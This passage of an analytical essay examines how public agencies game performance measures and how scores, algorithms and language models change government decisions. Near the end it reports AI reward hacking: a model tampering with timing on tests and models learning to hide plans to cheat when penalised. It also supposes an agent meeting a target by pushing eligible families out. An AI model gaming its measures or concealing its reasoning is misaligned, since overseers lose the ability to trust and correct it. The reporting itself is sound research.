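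This would help the public judge a system, but it wouldn't always help a person who wants to challenge her own result. She may need the exact weights to find the mistake, but those weights also allow people to game the score. The participants in Kenya who saw the formula received this kind of detail. The conflict arises when a formula relies on things people can easily change. For many other formulas, an agency could publish nearly everything at little risk.

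### Job-training agencies and their targets

Agencies respond to measures too. From 1983, the US government judged local training agencies under the Job Training Partnership Act partly by how many trainees had jobs after the course and how much they earned. Agencies that beat their targets received extra money.

The targets counted everyone who had a job after training, including people who would have found one anyway. An agency could therefore score well by accepting the most employable applicants, a practice known as cream-skimming. Campbell had described the same behaviour in an employment office in 1976.

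The evidence from the programme is mixed. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (1996), James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Christopher Taber found that staff at a Texas training centre preferred to help the applicants who were hardest to place, despite the targets. Their commitment to these applicants seems to have outweighed the incentive to meet the targets, which is possible under economic models of multitask work.

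In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Smith compared the measures with the results of a randomised trial of the programme. The short-term measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the long-term benefit of training. But cream-skimming had little effect on the programme's total benefit. If the most employable applicants gain about as much from training as anyone else, choosing them is unfair to the others but doesn't make the programme less effective.

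Agencies could also improve their figures without choosing different people, by timing their reports. An agency had some freedom over when to record that a trainee had finished, and the trainee's employment on that date counted towards its target. Suppose 60 of 100 trainees have jobs when the course ends. If the agency reports those 60 immediately and the others three months later, and a fifth of the others find work in the meantime, its placement rate rises from 60% to 68% without any extra help from the agency. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) found that agencies did time their reports strategically, and that doing so made the training less effective.

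### The error rate that sets a state's food bill

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. States run it, but the federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits. Under the budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025, many states will have to pay part of that cost from October 2027. Each state's share depends on its payment error rate, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026):

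| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 8% | 5% |
| 8% to 10% | 10% |
| Above 10% | 15% |

Supporters of the change argue that a state has little reason to prevent overpayments when somebody else pays for them. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins called the latest error rates "further proof that state accountability is severely lacking". Missouri's rate in the 2025 financial year was 8.7%. If the rate doesn't improve and benefits stay at about $1.5 billion a year, the state will owe $150 million.

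Reviewers calculate the SNAP payment error rate by rechecking a sample of households that receive benefits. They add up the overpayments and underpayments, ignoring small ones, and divide by the total benefits paid. The rate isn't a measure of fraud, because most errors are unintentional and an underpayment raises the rate as much as an overpayment of the same size.

This rate does not include wrongful refusals. If a family entitled to $200 a month receives only $100, the missing $100 counts toward the rate, but if the state wrongly turns the family away, none of the missing $200 does. The federal government tracks errors in refusals and closures through a separate measure, which has no effect on a state's share of the costs.

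A hypothetical state pays 1,000 households an average of $200 a month. Of these, 200 have earnings that change from week to week, and the state pays half of them $170 too much or too little. The errors come to $17,000 out of $200,000, or 8.5%. The state then starts requiring payslips every month, and 100 of the 200 households can't keep up and lose their benefits, although all of them are still eligible. If half of those 100 had been paid incorrectly, the remaining errors come to $8,500 out of $180,000, or 4.7%. The lower error rate reduces the state's share of the cost from 10% to nothing.

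States can also lower the rate honestly, by training staff, replacing old software or checking wages against employers' records. But these measures add to administrative costs, and the states' share of those costs rose from 50% to 75% in October 2026, so the same work now costs a state 50% more.

A third method is to manipulate the reviews. The federal government used to pay bonuses to states with low error rates. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle Justice Department allegations that they had biased their reviews to hide errors. The problem was common enough that the Agriculture Department published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. States now have far more money at stake than they did then.

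Because of the thresholds, Missouri would save nothing by cutting its rate from 8.7% to 8.1%, but would save $75 million by cutting it to 7.9%. The law also gives the states with the worst records more time to improve. States with a rate of at least 13.34% in 2025 pay nothing until at least the 2029 financial year, and states can still qualify for a delay through their 2026 rate. With benefits of $1.5 billion, a state at 13% would owe $225 million in the first year, while a state at 13.5% would owe nothing. A state slightly below that cutoff would therefore gain from making more mistakes, though Congress may have wanted to avoid overwhelming the weakest states.

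*The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that states' shares of benefit costs will also vary considerably from year to year for purely random reasons. A state's payment error rate is estimated from a sample, so it can change even when the state's work does not, and officials could be praised or blamed for a change that never happened. A state whose true error rate is always 7.5%, estimated with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, would owe 5% of its benefit costs in about 70% of years, at least 10% in about 27%, and nothing in 3%.

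Only nine states had SNAP payment error rates below 6% in 2025, while Alaska's was over 23%. These figures don't show how states have responded to the law. The National Governors Association's *NGA Statement on SNAP Payment Error Rates Data* (2026) points out that they cover October 2024 to September 2025, before states began a coordinated effort to reduce errors. The figures for the following year are due in mid-2027.

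In March 2026, about 37 million people received SNAP, nearly 5 million fewer than a year earlier. Some states may have made it harder to stay in the programme, but the same law also required more people to work, volunteer or train to receive benefits. To tell how much the error rate contributed to the fall, researchers would need to know how many of those who left were still eligible, and whether states with error rates near a threshold lost more people than others.

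### Contractors who are paid by results

A government that hires a company to help jobseekers can pay it for each person who finds work. The main argument is that taxpayers pay less if the company fails. Paying this way also leaves the company free to decide how to help, which should encourage new ideas. But the company has the same reason as a training agency to pick easy cases, and a more direct financial interest in doing so.

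The UK's Work Programme, which began in 2011, offered contractors larger payments for people who were harder to place, so that contractors would not neglect them. But the National Audit Office reported in 2014 that contractors had cut their planned spending on these people by more than half since bidding for the work. A larger payment can be a weaker incentive than a smaller one if the company thinks it is unlikely to earn it. For example, £12,000 for a person with a 5% chance of finding lasting work would be worth £600 to the company on average, while £4,000 for someone with a 40% chance would be worth £1,600.

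Australia also pays employment companies for placing people in jobs. The occupational therapist David O'Halloran argues in *Goodhart's Law and the overlooked complexities in Australia's employment services sector* (Pearls and Irritations) that these payments encourage quick, superficial placements at the expense of people's long-term prospects. He gives no figures, so the article is better evidence of critics' views than of how often the system fails. Even frequent short placements wouldn't prove his case without a comparison, because some jobseekers may only be able to find temporary work.

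In January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI and clinical staff to check whether certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations, meet Medicare's rules. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent.

The goal is to stop wasteful or inappropriate care, but refusing appropriate care also prevents spending. In an invented example, a company reviews 1,000 requests for treatments that cost $5,000 each, and 200 of them break the rules. It refuses 150 of these, along with 50 valid requests, which prevents $1 million of spending. If the company keeps 15%, it earns $150,000, including $37,500 from refusing valid requests. If 20 of the 50 patients with valid requests appeal successfully and the company loses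 its share for those cases, it still earns $22,500 from the 30 who gave up.

Medicare officials defend the design by pointing out that the trial doesn't change which treatments Medicare covers and that a qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse a request. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, and the companies' payments also depend on quality measures. How well these safeguards work will depend partly on whether the quality measures detect wrongful refusals that nobody appeals.

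The officials also reasonably point out that traditional Medicare, which WISeR modifies, generally pays doctors for each procedure, so a doctor can earn more by operating on patients who don't need it. Removing the companies' incentive to refuse care would leave that older incentive in place.

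## What does human deliberation do that a score cannot?

Colombian officials who changed the answers on a poverty test defeated a goal that nearly everyone understood, which was to insure poor families first. Many public decisions have no goal that clear. Suppose a housing office has one free flat and three applicants. The first has waited nine years. The second has waited one year and sleeps in her car. The third has waited three years and has a serious illness that her damp room makes worse. Three housing officers could agree on every fact in the files and still choose different people.

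Some critics of scoring start from this kind of disagreement. Their argument has four steps:

1. Informed people disagree about the goals of many public programmes.
2. Officials settle part of the disagreement as they decide cases. They give reasons, make exceptions and sometimes change their view of what the programme is for.
3. The designers of a score have to choose one reading of the goal in advance, and the agency then applies it to everyone.
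4. An agency that replaces deliberation with a score therefore changes the goal as well as the means of reaching it.

The computer scientist Narayanan (2025) argues for much of this in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* If he is right, a better label can't solve the whole problem, because people have to agree on a goal before they can test whether a proxy matches it.

### Do informed people disagree about the goal?

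The "neediest" candidate for a care package could be the person who is worst off today, the person who will decline fastest without it or the person it would help most. "Merit" is also open to dispute, because a panel hiring a benefits adviser must decide how to weigh speed in applying the rules against patience with an upset claimant. Officials must also judge who is "deserving". Johnson and Zhang (2019) report in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy* that American housing agencies tend to put veterans ahead of households that spend over 30% of their income on rent. They think helping the second group arguably fits the purpose of housing assistance better.

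Child welfare has the same difficulty. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months in an agency in the American Midwest, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. They point out that public agencies define outcomes such as need poorly and inconsistently. A person's circumstances can also improve and collapse several times, so it is hard to say when help has worked.

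The disagreement is smaller where the law is specific. An office calculating what a claimant earned last fortnight isn't choosing between values. American bail law can be nearly as narrow. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where judges must release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, and may not pursue any other aim.

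Even that law leaves open how much risk justifies jail. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people that dangerous. Someone who values a defendant's liberty less could accept the same predictions and set a much lower threshold.

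### Do officials really deliberate?

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract. How much speed they would give up for accuracy depends on how much of each is available, and they often find out only when they compare two actual policies. In Lindblom's account, they can agree that a policy is good without agreeing on an objective it serves. Narayanan thinks most public agencies still work this way, and that this is a serious obstacle for anyone who has to write down an objective before training a model.

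Officials can use individual cases to improve a policy. Suppose a housing office gives priority to people who sleep outdoors, and a woman applies who is sleeping on a violent former partner's sofa. She doesn't qualify, but the officer realises that the rule was meant to get people out of danger, makes an exception and asks a manager to rewrite the guidance. A scoring system would apply the existing rule, and staff might not review it until she complained.

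Much official work falls short of deliberation at its best. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges, who have more time and training than most caseworkers. Judges say they consider many factors when they set bail. But in one experiment, a simple rule with at most two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants, and a later study of two British courts found the same pattern. American federal courts have tests with up to 13 factors for whether two trademarks are confusingly similar, but seem to use only two.

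Officials also reach different answers to the same question. Studies of American asylum cases found extreme variation between judges even when courts assigned the cases at random. The best known, *Refugee Roulette* (2007) by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Each judge may have thought hard about every case, but the result depended so heavily on which judge heard the case that applicants did not benefit from a settled view of who deserves asylum.

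Officials settle disputed goals case by case in some decisions, but not in many others. They are most likely to do so when they write down their reasons and someone else reads them, as in an appeal or a meeting about a difficult file. A caseworker who clears forty files a day may never consider the programme's purpose.

### Can people deliberate about a formula?

People can argue about the formula itself. Suppose the housing office gives applicants 2 points for each year of waiting, 10 for having no home and 8 for a serious illness. The first applicant scores 18, the woman in the car 12 and the woman who is ill 14. If the committee thinks the woman in the car should come first, it can raise the points for having no home to 20, which takes her score to 22. It then has to defend giving homelessness the same weight as ten years of waiting. An officer who chose her without using points would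 have made a similar trade-off, but no one would have seen it.

People who can't rank their values in the abstract may be able to rank them once they see whom each version of a formula would pick. This is an advantage of written formulas, and it partly answers Lindblom. Narayanan himself suggests that agencies combine the choice of goals with building and testing the model.

The advantage is smaller for a trained model. If the office trains a model to predict which applicants will end up in hospital, nobody chooses the weight for waiting time. Nine years on the list counts only if it helps predict who will end up in hospital. The designers made their value judgement when they chose hospitalisation as the outcome to predict, and a committee may not think to look for it there.

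American officials proposed a score called LYFT, which would have ranked kidney patients by how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. It was rejected after public debate, partly because it would have given patients whose kidneys failed while they were young a better chance of a transplant, which weakened the incentive to look after their kidneys. But Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating organs have generally favoured the total benefit to patients over other moral considerations, such as what a patient deserves, and that this change in medical ethics happened without much public awareness or debate.

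A score can change the goal in welfare as well. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi's study of SISFOH, the system Peru uses to classify households by poverty. They argue that such systems can alter how a government defines social problems and who it thinks deserves support. *Datafication of Government* (Titus, 2023) draws on fieldwork in British public agencies and reports that ranking cases by risk differed significantly from earlier ways of working with vulnerable claimants. These case studies can show that officials' ideas changed, but not that the score was the only cause.

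The argument from disputed goals is therefore strongest against an agency that used to deliberate and then adopts a model without debating which outcome it should predict. It is weaker against a formula that a committee debates in public and revises when nobody can defend the results.

### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues against "predictive optimisation", in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. The Allegheny tool fits this definition, but Robodebt does not, because it used a hand-written rule and predicted nothing.

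They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight of the most consequential in detail. Developers typically promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Against these promises, Wang and colleagues set seven recurring flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Courts that predict who will miss a hearing tend to think about whom to detain, although they could help people to attend.
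- The label may not match the goal. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who was arrested.
- The training data may not match the people the tool is used on. In some places that use a popular American bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had 137 pieces of information about each defendant, but a model with two did almost as well.
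- Error rates differ between groups, and no technical adjustment can make every measure of fairness equal.
- People need explanations and appeals, which cost much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour in response to the score, which is Goodhart's law in the sense of gaming.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". They argue that the public accepted these tools because of the promises made for them, so an agency whose tool breaks those promises exceeds the power it was given, though they don't offer a full theory of legitimacy. They think developers should therefore have to justify a tool before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. The standard should be highest for governments, severe consequences, decisions people can't avoid and burdens such as detention.

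The eight cases can't support such a general presumption. Wang and colleagues drew their objections from past controversies and chose applications with serious consequences, so the objections could be expected to fit. They rate their own evidence as partial or circumstantial for well over half of the 56 combinations of objection and application, often because the developer had published so little.

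Most of the flaws are also matters of degree. The weak model of German jobseekers still identified far more of the long-term unemployed than random selection would have. A tool can fall short of its maker's promises and still be better than what it replaces. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

Their demand that developers present evidence first is easier to defend. An agency can compare its tool with existing practice before launch, as Amsterdam did, while someone the tool has wrongly flagged usually can't. It is also fair when the tool works well, because a developer with good evidence loses little by showing it.

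Deliberation is a secondary part of their argument. They observe that human decision-making is messy but lets people discuss bias and values as they go, whereas a fairness formula assumes that people have already agreed on what fairness means. They also object that prediction shifts authority from public representatives to technical staff and private companies.

### The usual alternative is a category or a queue

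Officials who help people in need seldom have full discretion, even without a model. In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue that critics often compare algorithms with the wrong alternative. American agencies mostly use what Johnson and Zhang call categorical prioritisation. Officials choose a few attributes that should count, use cut-offs to sort measures such as income into categories, and write rules that give each combination a priority.

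Such rules also settle what the goal means before anyone applies. They can be crude, since a family that earns a dollar too much may fall into a different category from its neighbours. Johnson and Zhang also describe a "transparency paradox", in which anyone can see which groups have priority but not why. In McCourt School's *How do policymakers decide whom to help?*, Johnson notes that points systems for housing vouchers often rank homelessness below age and disability. She suspects this reflects the political power of groups that speak for older and disabled people. An agency that used a model to predict who will become homeless would at least have to name the outcome it wants to prevent. People with addictions might then move up the list despite the stigma against them.

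Categories can also exclude people through paperwork. An agency that gives priority to disabled applicants usually requires proof of disability, and some who qualify lack the time or knowledge to get it. Johnson and Zhang suggest that a model could reduce this burden by using records the government already holds. This works only if the records are good, and South Africa's were not.

In *Hierarchies in the Decentralized Welfare State*, Zhang and Johnson (2023) analysed 1,398 local policies for allocating housing vouchers and found that many agencies chose not to draw fine distinctions between applicants. Those that did often favoured people with formal ties to the local community.

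Johnson defends categories because they let an agency recognise several values at once. One list can have places for veterans, disabled people and families in shelters, without anyone having to decide how much homelessness equals a year of military service. Narayanan makes a similar point about Covid-19 vaccines. One study estimated that giving scarce doses to the most socially active people would have saved far more lives than giving them to the oldest. But that policy would have rewarded people for mixing during an epidemic and neglected a duty to protect the frail. He thinks the categories the United States used reconciled these values notably well.

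Wang and colleagues add that agencies can fix the usual faults of categories. They could test their rules, and well-designed formulas that officials can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning in a range of tasks.

When the alternative to a score is a list of categories, an official working through the list isn't deliberating about individual cases either. The argument from disputed goals then has to rest on how people chose the categories, which may have involved open debate or only unrecorded lobbying.

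### Who makes better bail decisions?

Researchers have compared officials with scores most closely in bail decisions. A judge has to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. Researchers can later see what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done, which is called the selective labels problem. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can learn something about the people a strict judge would have jailed from the defendants a lenient judge released.

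Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in 2018 to compare judges with a machine-learning model. In the simulation, the model could cut crime, which mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could do so while also reducing racial disparities. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than the riskiest of the remaining defendants.

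The judges relied on a proxy of their own, the current charge. They gave it too much weight, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better at reducing crime than they did. Since the model had learned only from the judges' decisions, its main advantage was probably consistency.

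To test whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the 70 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have produced 11 such cases, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. Leniency can't explain the difference, because both groups are the same size.

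Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make good use of information the algorithm didn't have, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

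*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation based on a simple risk score. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for more people who would not have offended if released without it.

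These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Dane County recommendations called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while a judge deciding without them imposed it in 25%. A stricter threshold produces more false positives even if the score ranks people well, and Angelova and colleagues designed their comparison to remove that effect. The algorithms also differed, since Dane County's used only nine factors about the defendant's age and criminal history. Together the studies suggest that a good model ranks defendants more accurately than most judges do, but that a court can lose this advantage by setting a threshold that doesn't match its goal.

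A score suits bail decisions much better than asylum decisions, because in bail the law narrows the goal and the outcome usually becomes known. The variation between asylum judges in Miami shows that they were inconsistent, but no later record reveals which of them was right. A formula would have given similar applicants the same answer without showing that it was the correct one. A formula for choosing which of three people gets a flat would have the same limitation.

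### Does a person in the loop preserve deliberation?

Most agencies promise that an official will make the final decision. This preserves deliberation only if the official is willing to disagree with the score and has good reasons for doing so.

Officials often disagree with scores. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 25% of cases when the judge had seen it and 30% when the judge hadn't. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts doesn't suggest over-reliance, and note that the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia declined over time.

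However, an effect that is small on average can be large in marginal cases. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive recommendations. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. If 10 of every 100 cases are marginal and lenient decisions among them rise from 5 to 7, the overall rate rises by only two percentage points.

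Albright's results suggest that judges were responding partly to a change in the blame they would face for mistakes. A judge who releases someone against advice may be blamed if it goes wrong, whereas one who follows the advice can point to it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this effect by treating a recommendation as a default and assuming that departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker. Officials may therefore defer even when they think the score is wrong, and better training in statistics wouldn't stop them.

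The reasons for overriding a score also vary in quality. Virginia's judges tended to be more lenient than the sentencing tool recommended when defendants were young. Youth can raise the risk of reoffending, but many people think it also makes a person less blameworthy. The tool's designers had not allowed for that, so the judges were bringing back a value that the prediction left out. But the judges also departed from the tool to give Black defendants longer sentences. In Albright's study, judges followed lenient recommendations unevenly, which widened the gap between Black and White defendants with identical scores.

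An override that makes predictions worse may still serve some other goal. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) checked this in a pilot at a city inspections department, described in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*. Both algorithms they tested predicted better than the inspectors, who often overrode them. The overrides did not improve decisions on the department's other objectives either, so in this case discretion seems to have reduced accuracy without any benefit they could measure.

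How closely people pay attention may depend on the tool. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The effect came from the more experienced recruiters. If an agency improves its model, its staff may therefore watch less carefully for the mistakes that remain.

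Rules that require human oversight are often based on the assumption that it works. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight required. He thinks the rules can make matters worse, because they reassure the public about faulty tools and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who signed the decision. Narayanan describes a similar habit among companies, which sell a product as fully automated and, after it makes mistakes, point to fine print requiring a human to decide. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it for public approval, before they adopt the tool.

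The evidence from courts qualifies Green's view, since some judges do correct an algorithm successfully. But only about one in ten did so in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, and a rule that gives everyone the same power to override the algorithm doesn't limit that power to the judges who use it well.

Even a well-judged override settles only one case. If a housing officer moves the woman on the sofa up the list, the next woman in her position will get the same low score unless someone reads the officer's reasons and changes the formula. Some officials alter the answers they enter so that the computer gives the result they think is just. This may help the applicant, but the formula then seems to work when the agency checks its records. Australia's aged-care assessors have had even less discretion, because they can't change a funding class they believe is wrong.

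### Allegheny's call screeners

For a time, a technical fault caused the scoring tool used by child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County to display wrong scores for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the screeners changed their behaviour after the county introduced the tool, but were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners could not see the correct score, so they must have been relying on other information, such as what the caller had told them.

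Screeners also seem to have reduced one of the tool's disparities. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and White children in the rate of investigation, compared with 9% when screeners made the decisions. In interviews, the workers described looking at the family's whole situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. The smaller gap doesn't prove that their decisions were better, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if investigations reached every child in danger and no others.

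The screeners' knowledge matters because the tool's data are uneven. Wang and colleagues point out that it draws on records of public services, so a family that pays for private therapy has fewer records than one that uses a public clinic. A screener may realise that a file is long because a parent asked for help, which the model could count as a sign of risk. Oregon dropped a similar tool after critics drew attention to racial bias in Allegheny's.

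These results are more encouraging than those from bail courts, perhaps because the screener talks to the person who reports the child and hears details that never reach the database. In the transcripts that Wildeman studied, a worker who dismissed a score as lacking context may have spotted a mistake or may have been defending a first impression. In Allegheny, researchers could tell the difference because the software fault let them later compare the score the screener saw with the correct one.

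## What changes when a capable AI system makes the decision?

Allegheny's screeners could doubt a wrong score because they had spoken to the person who reported concerns about the child. When a language model reads the file and recommends a decision, the agency may have nobody who knows the case that well.

### What governments use language models for

The fullest public count of government AI uses comes from the United States. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Of those whose stage is known, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage. Much of the work is clerical. Government Executive (2026) lists summarising text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots among the common uses.

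Staff can correct a draft or summary if they read it carefully, but when a model judges a case, its answer becomes part of the decision. The line between these two uses is hard to draw. The government now calls a use "high-impact" if it is "the principal basis" for an outcome, and agencies reported 445 such uses. An earlier test also covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome. After the change, agencies downgraded 32 uses, more than half of them because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably exempt from the stricter rules too, even though a manager who interviews the ten people with the best AI summaries has let the model do much of the choosing.

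American states have gone further into casework, running unemployment claims, court cases and permits through AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). The federal veterans' department says AI will not replace its claims processors, although a member of Congress said some of them had reported incorrect AI output (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

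When people use AI to write submissions, agencies may receive more text than their staff can read, which adds to the pressure to let a model read it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions of AI helping to flood a service with submissions. Some German social courts largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

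### The veterans' contracts

In March 2025 the software engineer Sahil Lavingia joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit the Trump administration had set up to cut federal spending. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had tens of thousands. By his second day, Lavingia had written a program that used a language model to identify contracts the department could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and published its findings that June.

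The program labelled contracts that the department could cancel "munchable". The main test was whether a contract directly supported patient care. The model also had to flag diversity programmes and work that the department's own staff could easily do, but the prompt left several terms undefined. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words.

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. One was for internet access, which the model labelled "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". Another was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that nurses use to move patients. The model had extracted no information about that contract, and flagged it for lack of evidence that it was medical. The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

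Lavingia had to use an old model. A newer one could read whole contracts and make fewer mistakes about money, but it would still be given the same test. "Direct patient care" was the wrong proxy for what veterans need, because a hospital also needs internet access and working lifts. A more capable model might guess that Lavingia wanted to keep contracts for such things, but it would then be deciding for itself what the department should pay for. The test of whether staff could do the work had a similar gap, because the department had a hiring freeze and there might be no staff to take the work on.

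Lavingia revised the prompt as he went, probably after a colleague complained that it wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every correction based on past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. If a designer corrects only those errors, the model will flag more contracts, whether or not the flags are right.

The effect on veterans is unclear. The department says its staff reviewed each decision several times, and Lavingia says nobody cancelled a contract without human review. ProPublica found that at least two dozen contracts on the list had been cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research, but the department might have cancelled some of them anyway. After Lavingia published the code, contractors wrote to ask how to keep their contracts. They could easily have tried adding a few words about patient care to the first page.

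### A longer search for high scores

Lavingia's model only sorted a list. A stronger optimiser can also try many ways of reaching a high score, including some its designers did not foresee.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on the damage from optimising a proxy. Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The prediction is a proxy for what people want. The researchers used one large reward model to represent the true goal and trained smaller ones as proxies to imitate it. They generated many answers to each question and kept the one that a small model scored highest. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score typically rose and then fell. Better-trained proxies could be optimised harder before the true score fell.

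They fitted the true score with the formula

*d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the chatbot's usual ones, *α* is the initial benefit of selection and *β* is how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. When the system keeps the best of *n* answers, *d*² is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.2 for *β*, the results are:

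| Answers compared | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Software that compares a million options goes well past the point where further search does harm, which a person comparing a dozen never reaches. The million-option search still does better than the dozen-option search here, but the loss can be much worse when errors are heavy-tailed.

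Newer systems can also tamper with the measurement. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had done this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research programming tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for instance, it interfered with the timing. On a broader set of tasks the rate was below 1%, perhaps because the model had fewer chances to see how METR would score it. In the same year, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing down plans to cheat could teach it to hide them and keep cheating.

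All of these experiments took place outside government, and their results apply to some public uses more than others. An office that ranks 10,000 claims has only 10,000 to choose from, however capable its model is. A better model will match the label more closely, which doesn't help if the label is wrong. The American hospital software predicted costs well, but cost was the wrong label. A longer search matters more if an agency gives an AI agent a target and lets the agent decide how to meet it. An agent told to lower a state's food-benefit error rate might discover that demanding payslips every month works, because families with irregular earnings drop out.

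### Fewer people to refuse

Staff can limit the harm from a bad measure by ignoring it, as those at the Texas training centre did when they favoured the applicants who were hardest to place in jobs. If an AI system lets an agency employ fewer staff, fewer people can do this.

In April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million in total. The endowment normally sends each application through expert reviewers, staff and an advisory council before its chair decides. For DOGE's review, the endowment's staff listed the grants that might involve diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then took the grants that staff had marked as not applicable, pasted short descriptions of them into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted answers under 120 characters and did not define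 DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments.

The details come from federal judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The endowment's acting chair, who didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT, asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no link to DEI. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE worked fast to stop government employees "dragging their feet on cancellations".

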